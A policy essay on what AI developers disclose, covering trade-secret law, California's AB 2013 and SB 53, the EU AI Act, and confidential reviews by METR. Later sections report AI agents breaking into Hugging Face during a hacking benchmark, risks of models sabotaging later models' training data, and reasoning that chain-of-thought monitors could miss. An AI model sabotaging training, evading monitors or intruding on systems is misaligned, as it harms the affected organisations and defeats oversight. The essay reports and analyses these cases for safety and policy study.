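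Meta listed the kinds of content it restricted in Llama 2, such as terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. It published no such list for Llama 4 and no technical report. Competition is a particularly poor explanation here because any competitor can download Llama 4 and test how it responds. A list would have been more useful to a small company deciding whether to build a product on the model than to a competitor.

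However, a company can lose a point without becoming more secretive. Meta disclosed the number of chips for its 2024 entry but gave 7.38 million chip-hours for Llama 4 instead. The researchers counted this as a partial regression because the chip count was missing, even though chip-hours are better for estimating compute.

### What direct competitors hide

OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 items. Their total scores differ by 11 points, so they could have matched on at most 89. OpenAI also missed 52 of the 54 items that Anthropic missed. Amazon and Google, which both run large cloud businesses, matched on 82 items.

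This similarity could arise because competitors have the same secrets to protect, but it could also arise because they got the same legal advice or copied each other's documents. Companies that disclose little will also match on many items whatever their reasons for withholding. Midjourney and xAI matched on 88 items even though one makes images and the other a chatbot, and any two companies with 14 points each must match on at least 72.

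Competition can also keep an item secret even when developers would lose little if they all published it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic would each lose slightly by revealing their training compute, but would gain about as much from seeing the other's figure. Neither has a reason to go first, because it would help its rival and might get nothing in return. That both withhold the figure therefore doesn't prove that a rule requiring both to publish it would do either much harm.

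Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, some of them for information about how people use its models. It has published findings from a million consumer conversations with Claude, and OpenAI could use those findings to learn what Anthropic's customers want. Anthropic evidently thought they were worth publishing, even though they are probably more commercially useful than much of what companies withhold.

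### Company choice or outside pressure

Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices matter more than pressures on the whole industry. Scores for inputs ranged from zero to IBM's full 34, which could not happen if those pressures made secrecy unavoidable. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did, including its licensed data sources. In the Index's first edition, in 2023, no company scored above 54 out of 100, but at least one company earned the point for each of 82 items, so companies could have become much more open by copying each other's best practices.

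But IBM and Writer had less to lose than the leading developers. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on research compute. In the cost formula, V (the value of a month's lead) must be far lower for Granite, which anyone can download, than for a model that leads the market. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it. IBM's score therefore shows that a company can collect and publish all this information, but not that OpenAI could do so without losing much to competitors.

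Having more to lose doesn't consistently make companies more secretive, though. Google trains some of the most capable models in the world and earned eight points for inputs, while Mistral, which had less of a lead to protect, earned none. Mistral's total fell from 55 to 18 between 2024 and 2025, and its flagship changed from a downloadable model to a closed one. Having more to lose also doesn't explain why Google, Meta and xAI didn't name the outsiders they hired to assess risk, when OpenAI and Anthropic did.

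Companies also differ in what they gain from openness. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the risk of that model failing, so it has reason to ask where the data came from and how the developer tested the model. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds. Most people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday won't ask. On this explanation, competition also leads companies to disclose what wins customers, which helps to explain why they publish roadmaps and capability scores that rivals can read.

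### Copyright and liability

Companies earned only 15% of the points for disclosing the size, composition and availability of their data, their lowest score on any major group of items. Fear of copyright lawsuits could explain much of this secrecy, especially since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release downloadable models, offer a partial test of whether competition explains what developers withhold. They disclosed how much data they used, but not the mix of languages or subjects. Because their parameter counts were already public, a rival could use the amount of data to estimate the training compute. The companies were therefore willing to reveal their compute but not the contents of their data. Either fear of copyright claims or a wish to protect a good data mixture would explain this.

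Licensed data better separates competition from copyright as explanations for withholding. A publisher that has sold a licence has little reason to sue over the same text, but a rival that learned of the deal could seek its own licence from that publisher. Only IBM properly disclosed its licensed sources. Amazon mentioned a deal with The New York Times without making clear whether it had others. Competition seems a better explanation than copyright here, though contracts may also require developers to keep deals confidential. Developers could also have a legal motive, because paying one publisher for its text makes it harder to argue in court that nobody needs a licence.

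Liability is a more natural explanation for missing risk results. A developer that publishes a failure rate gives an injured customer evidence that it knew about the problem. All 13 companies did publish their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court. Fear of liability may discourage disclosure, but it doesn't always prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic have many users who could sue, yet they published more about risks than most of the companies.

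### When no rival would see the answer

Outsiders could learn more about developers' motives by looking at what they share confidentially. A company worried only about rivals should be willing to show its data to an auditor in confidence. Amazon said that no third party had direct access to the data for its models, and Google wouldn't say whether anyone did. A company worried about rivals might still be cautious because an auditor could leak the data, while one worried about copyright might be cautious because a court could order the auditor to testify.

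This kind of evidence may become more common. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. If a developer willingly gives a regulator the risk results it withholds from the public, it may be worried about competitors, although it could also be avoiding bad publicity. If it withholds the results from the regulator too, competition is a much less convincing reason.

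## Where law draws the line between safety information and trade secrets

Chemical companies objected to publishing their safety data long before AI developers did. They have to test their products for harm and give the results to a regulator, but they don't always want anyone else to see the results. American courts and legislatures have had decades to work out which of these objections are fair, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

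### Pesticides, industrial chemicals and robotaxis

Monsanto spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would not register them without it. In 1978, Congress opened most such data to the public, and Monsanto sued. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this clause protects trade secrets. Whether publishing them would be a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it gave the data to the EPA.

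| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA could not reveal data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The public could see health and safety data | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, the government promised to keep Monsanto's data secret, so it would have to pay the company if it broke that promise. From 1978, Monsanto knew the disclosure rules and chose to submit its data anyway in return for the right to sell its products.

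The Court also distinguished two ways publication can cost a company money. The loss can be a taking if a competitor uses the data to improve its own product. But if customers stop buying the company's product because the data reveal harmful side effects, the company hasn't lost a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a developer whose sales fell because its system card reported frequent deception could not claim that publication had taken a trade secret.

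For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act draws the line by type of information. Section 14(b) denies confidentiality to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, including the underlying data. It still protects manufacturing processes and the proportions of ingredients in a mixture. The EPA can publish production volumes as totals, or as ranges if a total would reveal confidential information.

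To keep other information confidential, a company generally has to state that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm and that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering. For the second condition, the company has to consider how much time a rival would have saved without the disclosure. Most protection lapses after ten years unless the company renews its claim.

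If the same rule applied to a language model, the public would see the results of a biology test, while the developer could keep its data mixture secret. The underlying data are a harder case. A rival can't learn how to make a chemical from the number of rats that fell ill, but it could train a model on the tasks and graded transcripts behind an AI safety test. Applying section 14(b) to AI unchanged would therefore reveal more to competitors than it does in chemicals.

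Courts sometimes let companies keep safety information secret. In January 2022, the robotaxi company Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application that someone had requested under the state's public records law. Those parts described how Waymo's cars handle certain emergencies, when people step in remotely and how the company analyses collisions. The DMV had let Waymo black them out, but when the requester objected, the agency left Waymo to seek a court order. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the following month.

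A rival could plausibly have copied a good emergency procedure, so Waymo's claim had some basis. The DMV had also read the unredacted application. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the DMV had asked the right questions about the emergencies, because the redactions covered much of the information they needed.

### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers no option to black anything out. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a high-level summary of the data used to develop it. The law covers systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through its 12 topics, which ask:

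- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and how they serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain personal information, consumer data or material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
- when the developer collected and first used them
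- whether the developer used synthetic data

The list doesn't include mixture proportions or the details of filtering rules. The law exempts models used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence, but, as Hattingh points out, it makes no exception for trade secrets. LawAI notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition.

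### xAI's three claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day. In January, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the federal court to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

xAI's first claim was that California was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. Under federal and state law, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. xAI described confidentiality agreements, security alerts and rules that limit each employee to the datasets they need. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them.

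The motion's best example concerns legal data. Most developers would think of federal and state court websites, but some might also use Justia, a free legal website, or the Government Publishing Office. Naming a source could help a rival that had overlooked it. The argument about dataset size is much weaker, because a rival can't learn from a total which data to get. xAI partly conceded the point about data cleaning, objecting to the question only if the law required more than a yes or no.

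xAI argued that forced publication is a taking in itself, because a trade secret is worthless to its owner once everyone can use it. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument about trade secrets. The company also made a more conventional argument, which asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations.

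The most useful precedent for a challenge to AB 2013 is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand of cigarettes in descending order of amount, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement as a taking. One judge wrote that a state that wants to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". But a ranked list of additives reveals much of a recipe, and AB 2013 doesn't ask developers to rank their data sources.

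The timing in *Monsanto* makes xAI's expectations argument harder. The company started work in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and it says it had no reason to expect such a law. But it released Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025, after the governor signed the bill. For the older data, California never gave xAI an explicit promise like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978.

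xAI does have a reply. Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, but developers don't need a licence to sell a chatbot. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. That case was about physical property, so it may not help a company that only has to publish a summary.

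xAI's second claim was that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, protects the company from having to describe its data. xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs, which they can learn from tests and model cards, and that only competitors could use information about datasets. That argument favors publishing test results over publishing nothing, but xAI had not published many. It earned no points for risks or safeguards in Wan and colleagues' index.

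Finally, xAI called the law too vague to obey. It doesn't define "dataset", and xAI said it couldn't tell whether a summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages. In its complaint, PPC Land reported, xAI asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a source or had to mention individual sites such as the Library of Congress. The objection has some force, because naming "the Internet" would tell a rival nothing, while naming individual sites would give it something to look for.

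### Why the judge refused

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to get the injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win, and he found that it had not done so on any of its claims.

The takings claim failed because xAI described the AI industry in general. It said that many developers' datasets overlap and that the differences are valuable, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. In their summary of the order in *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic quote the judge as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", but he wanted facts about xAI's datasets.

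A company can't describe a trade secret in public without losing it, but courts can let companies file sensitive material under seal. xAI could have told the judge about one unusual dataset without telling OpenAI.

The law firm Jones Walker notes in *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. No court has decided whether those summaries contain enough detail, so they don't prove that compliance is harmless. But xAI has since made its own position harder to defend by publishing, as SpaceXAI, an EU summary that mentions posts on X and records of work in Cursor. It can't claim that facts on its own website are secret.

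The outcome of the speech claim depended on whether the summaries count as commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech. Judge Bernal thought they probably do, because they help people choose between competing products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. PPC Land reports that xAI's argument that no consumer could use the information "strained credulity". But the judge said the record did not yet show whether the law went further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim.

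He was less receptive to the vagueness argument, since xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He left open some questions about the law's reach, such as whether a developer that builds another company's model into its product must describe the data used to train that model.

The judge found that xAI had not justified emergency relief on the evidence so far, but did not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI could still win its takings claim with specific evidence about its datasets, and it could still win its speech claim if California asks for more information than it needs.

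### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Law360's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California replied in July that xAI had still not identified a specific secret that the law would make it publish. In September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

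A group led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed a brief supporting California. The group compared the summary to an ingredient label and noted that the law doesn't require developers to hand over datasets or source code. The comparison is a little awkward because Massachusetts lost a case about an ingredient list in *Philip Morris*, though that case concerned takings, not speech. The group asked the judges to apply an even more lenient test, which courts use for factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an account of a separate brief, also calls for a relaxed test.

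The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions on disclosure laws for drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The lower-court case is on hold, and developers still have to post their summaries.

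The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, only partly favours California. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court blocked, for now, a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and a separate law on reporting climate-related risks. It did not regard the blocked reports as commercial speech.

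A training data summary looks more like a company's report on its own emissions, because it describes what went into the company's own product, while a report on how a model might contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the blocked climate-risk reports. So the catastrophe reports, which matter most for safety, may be easier to challenge on speech grounds than the data summaries, even though they contain fewer trade secrets. A state could answer that preventing mass deaths justifies a disclosure rule even under the strictest test.

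### Redaction in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, requires those riskier documents. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The state's public records law doesn't cover these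 confidential reports, so a developer shouldn't have to go to court to keep them secret, as Waymo did.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the redacted information for five years.

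SB 53's requirement to justify redactions improves on the single "proprietary" label that Anthropic gave Wan and colleagues for 27 different items. A developer that redacts a failure rate as a trade secret has to say so, and readers can then ask how a rival would use it. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send anyone the unredacted version, so perhaps nobody outside the company checks the justification unless the attorney general investigates.

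Omitting a detail is easier than redacting it, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments and a developer doesn't have to justify what it leaves out of a summary. For example, it could report a score without mentioning that better scaffolding would have raised it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a reader would have to suspect an omission before complaining about it.

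New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol with no redactions except those required by federal law. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. After negotiations with the governor, the state rewrote the act to largely follow California's SB 53, including its approach to redaction. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days.

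Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to survive trade-secret challenges more easily than AB 2013 because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent deaths and damage on a huge scale. He adds that the exemption creates its own problems. It makes the laws easier to defend in court by letting developers decide, at least at first, what counts as a secret.

### Full reports for the EU's regulator

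The EU's AI Act requires developers to record much more than the American laws do, but much of that information goes only to regulators. The developer of a general-purpose model must document its architecture, parameter count, training methods, data, compute and energy use, and must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Google wouldn't tell Wan and colleagues how much compute it had used, but it can't refuse on the same grounds to tell the AI Office, which has a legal duty to protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents, from which the developer can leave out trade secrets.

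The public gets the training-data summary. The Act's preamble says the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections, to protect trade secrets while helping copyright holders.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their safety duties. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework and to a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to train a rival's model, and random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering ones.

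The public sees much less under the Code. Signatories promise to publish summaries of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material to protect their safeguards or "sensitive commercial information". That phrase could cover a product plan or an embarrassing cost, even if neither is a trade secret. Unlike SB 53, the Code doesn't require developers to mark and justify each removal.

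xAI signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025 but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. It was therefore willing to show a regulator its safety reports a few months before it sued to avoid describing its data to the public. This fits a fear of competitors, who would not see the safety reports. It fits a fear of copyright claims equally well, and the transparency chapter it declined to sign mostly concerns documents that the public would never see.

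### Who sees what

The table shows what a large developer of a highly capable model must disclose under each set of rules. New York's law is similar to SB 53.

| | California AB 2013 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and size of training data | Public, in summary | Not required | Public in summary, more to the AI Office |
| Architecture, size, training compute | Not required | Not required | Confidential, on request |
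| Training methods | Not required | Not required | Confidential, on request |
| Results of tests for severe risks | Not required | Public, in summary | Confidential in full, public summary where necessary |
| Samples from those tests | Not required | Not required | Confidential |
| Safeguards | Not required | Public, with redactions | Confidential in full, public summary where necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Confidential summaries | No separate regular report |
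| Serious incidents | Not required | Confidential | Confidential |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its architecture, training compute or training recipe, so the worry that rivals would learn how it builds its models isn't a good reason to oppose all of them. AB 2013 comes closest to requiring such disclosure, because a developer could have to name a data source that its rivals have overlooked, but xAI hasn't yet shown a court that it has one.

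The law also keeps some safety information confidential for reasons other than protecting trade secrets. A rival would gain little from most incident reports, for example, but a legislature may still want to keep them private at first because companies report accidents more candidly when the report won't be in the news the next day.

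## Redaction and confidential review as ways to limit the cost

California's SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions, but it does not require anyone outside the company to read the unredacted text. Some developers have voluntarily let an outside reviewer read everything under a confidentiality agreement and then tell the public whether the redacted passages matter.

This should cost the developer much less than publishing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publishing a document would cost $100 million, and that a reviewer who reads it has a 2% chance of leaking it to the rival. The expected cost of showing it to that reviewer is $2 million. With four reviewers who are each as likely to leak, the chance of at least one leak is

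1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078

and the expected cost is nearly $8 million. The 2% is invented, and a developer may think the real figure is higher. But a developer that refuses a confidential review on competitive grounds has to argue that the reviewer can't keep a secret, as well as that the secret is valuable.

### Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic examined whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe, for example by poisoning a later model's training data. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic asked METR to review the report before publication.

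METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure. On 20 August, Anthropic sent a small team at METR the draft report, showing the passages it planned to remove and the replacement text. METR asked for more evidence, which Anthropic provided in writing and in calls. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions its judgement depended on, such as that training had not silently reduced one of the abilities in question. After several rounds of revision, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information and made no changes to it. The report and the review both came out on 28 October.

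METR answered four questions about the redactions:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Are the reasons it gave in public good ones?
3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Do any of them affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details of how it filters data and trains models, and how one generation differs from the next. It marked each redaction in the text, so readers could tell which parts were complete. METR agreed that the details would plausibly benefit competitors, and thought that publishing them would do little for safety, or even harm it.

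Two of the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and its new algorithms need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to remove both, but persuaded the company to tell readers that METR had seen the evidence.

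The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's experiments with cheating showed that such pressure can make the reasoning unreliable as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Readers got the correction even though Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain confidential.

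Anthropic used the same approach again in 2026, when it gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For another risk report that February, METR saw five passages omitted from the public version, as it explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### Four companies in one report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could release. METR then wrote the public report.

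The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, none of the companies removed anything important to METR's conclusions. It admits that this judgement of importance was subjective, and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

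The treatment of model architecture in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows how well redaction and confidential review can work. Safety reviewers want to know whether a model can reason at length without writing anything down, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss that reasoning. The answer depends on the architecture, which the companies keep secret. The report could still state that none of the four companies' most capable models can carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. A rival learns that the other leaders haven't adopted a design that allows silent reasoning, which may be slightly useful, but not how many layers their models have or how to build one.

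### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each removal, and the report opens with much the same statement about redactions as the *Frontier Risk Report*.

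Some of the marked gaps are puzzling. OpenAI removed part of the name one agent gave itself. The private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published verbatim, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A hundred short excerpts would be nearly useless as training data, given that s1 used 1,000 complete traces. OpenAI may have worried that the wording would reveal something about how it trained the model, but readers can't judge whether it would.

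The most important omission marked in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which the report describes as an internal-only research prototype. That information might help explain why the model behaved as it did. The statement at the top of the report offers no reassurance about this omission, because it covers only removals that the report doesn't mention.

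A statement about redactions also cannot cover what the reviewers never saw. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 on their third visit, chosen by a broader search. METR says the later visits led it to revise the report significantly. If METR had published after the first visit, it could have truthfully said that OpenAI had removed nothing important, but readers would still have had an incomplete account.

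OpenAI and the reviewers had also agreed to leave out several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards were effective, so the review produced no answers to those questions that could be redacted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

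| | Sabotage report, 2025 | *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Hugging Face report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the public document | Anthropic, with a separate review by METR | METR | METR and Redwood |
| What the reviewers saw | The full draft and some internal evidence | Internal models and non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages |
| What the company could remove | Passages of its own report, and confidential information in the review | Its own non-public information | Non-public information other than the scope and terms |
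| How readers could tell | A mark at each gap | A note if METR thought the removal highly relevant | A note where both sides agreed on wording |

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position towards some evaluators.

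The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

An outside evaluator could carry one developer's secrets to another, but developers already run much the same risk whenever an engineer leaves for a competitor. An evaluator who moved between two companies every week would pose a greater risk, so a ban on working at both at once seems reasonable. A waiting period between companies would be harder to justify, because few people can do this work and comparing companies is part of its value. Having a company employee present might also protect secrets, but it could make staff less willing to tell the evaluator about a problem.

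Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

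The two companies' replies therefore describe different powers. A company could abuse a right to remove secrets, but the evaluator can still tell readers that something is missing. If the company must approve the whole report, it can block a conclusion that contains no secrets. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, that clause could also give it considerable control over findings.

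More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from evaluators asking for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The signers also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first choice, the AI business Faculty, doesn't fit that condition well because its owner, the consultancy Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, though it has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

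### OpenAI's agreements in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two labs that study models' behaviour and internal workings, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed terms come from Apollo, which is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

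Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. This helps readers notice when a company withholds information, as Grossman's and Milgrom's models require. Under the *Frontier Risk Report*'s rules, by contrast, any company could have left the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

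The other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

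Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of that, since evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold material for "IP protection". (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Choosing the staff is the more worrying power, because OpenAI could keep an evaluator away from the one person who knows about a problem, and the evaluator might never know to ask.

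### When the secret is the evidence

Redaction works well when the secret and the safety finding are separate facts, such as a dangerous recipe and how often a model refuses to provide it. But the secret effective compute estimate was part of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was safe. METR said it could not directly check the estimate, so the public is relying on a reviewer that partly relied on Anthropic. The figure is also legitimately sensitive because, like exact training compute, it could reveal an efficiency advantage.

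A developer that withholds details may still be able to publish something useful. For example, it could say that effective compute rose by less than a factor of ten, if that is true and rules out a dramatic jump in ability. It could also let METR check the conclusion by comparing two models on the same tasks, which METR can do without knowing how the developer trained them. These approaches won't always work. Someone who wants to know why OpenAI's prototype broke into another company may need to know exactly what behaviour its training rewarded.

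### Reviewers who need to be invited back

Companies let METR in voluntarily and can refuse next time. METR did not take payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. But it wrote that it was aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents, and that this affected its drafting, editing and redaction. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

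METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, and its reviewers do publish bad news. For example, METR says that a staff member who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents discovered several new vulnerabilities. But METR's caution about comparisons can keep useful information from readers. If one company monitored its agents much less carefully than the other three, customers and employees would want to know which one, and naming it would give rivals little to copy.

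Employees may become cautious too. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the former employees may tell the next evaluator less.

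### What readers take on trust

Readers of the sabotage review cannot see the redacted passages, which include part of the evidence that Anthropic's conclusion extends to Opus 4.1. METR's endorsement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's assurance alone, but readers can easily overestimate what it covers. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post by an outside reader, praises the scheme and says that METR verified the claims behind the redactions. METR had asked to interview several employees privately to see whether their accounts matched the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring.

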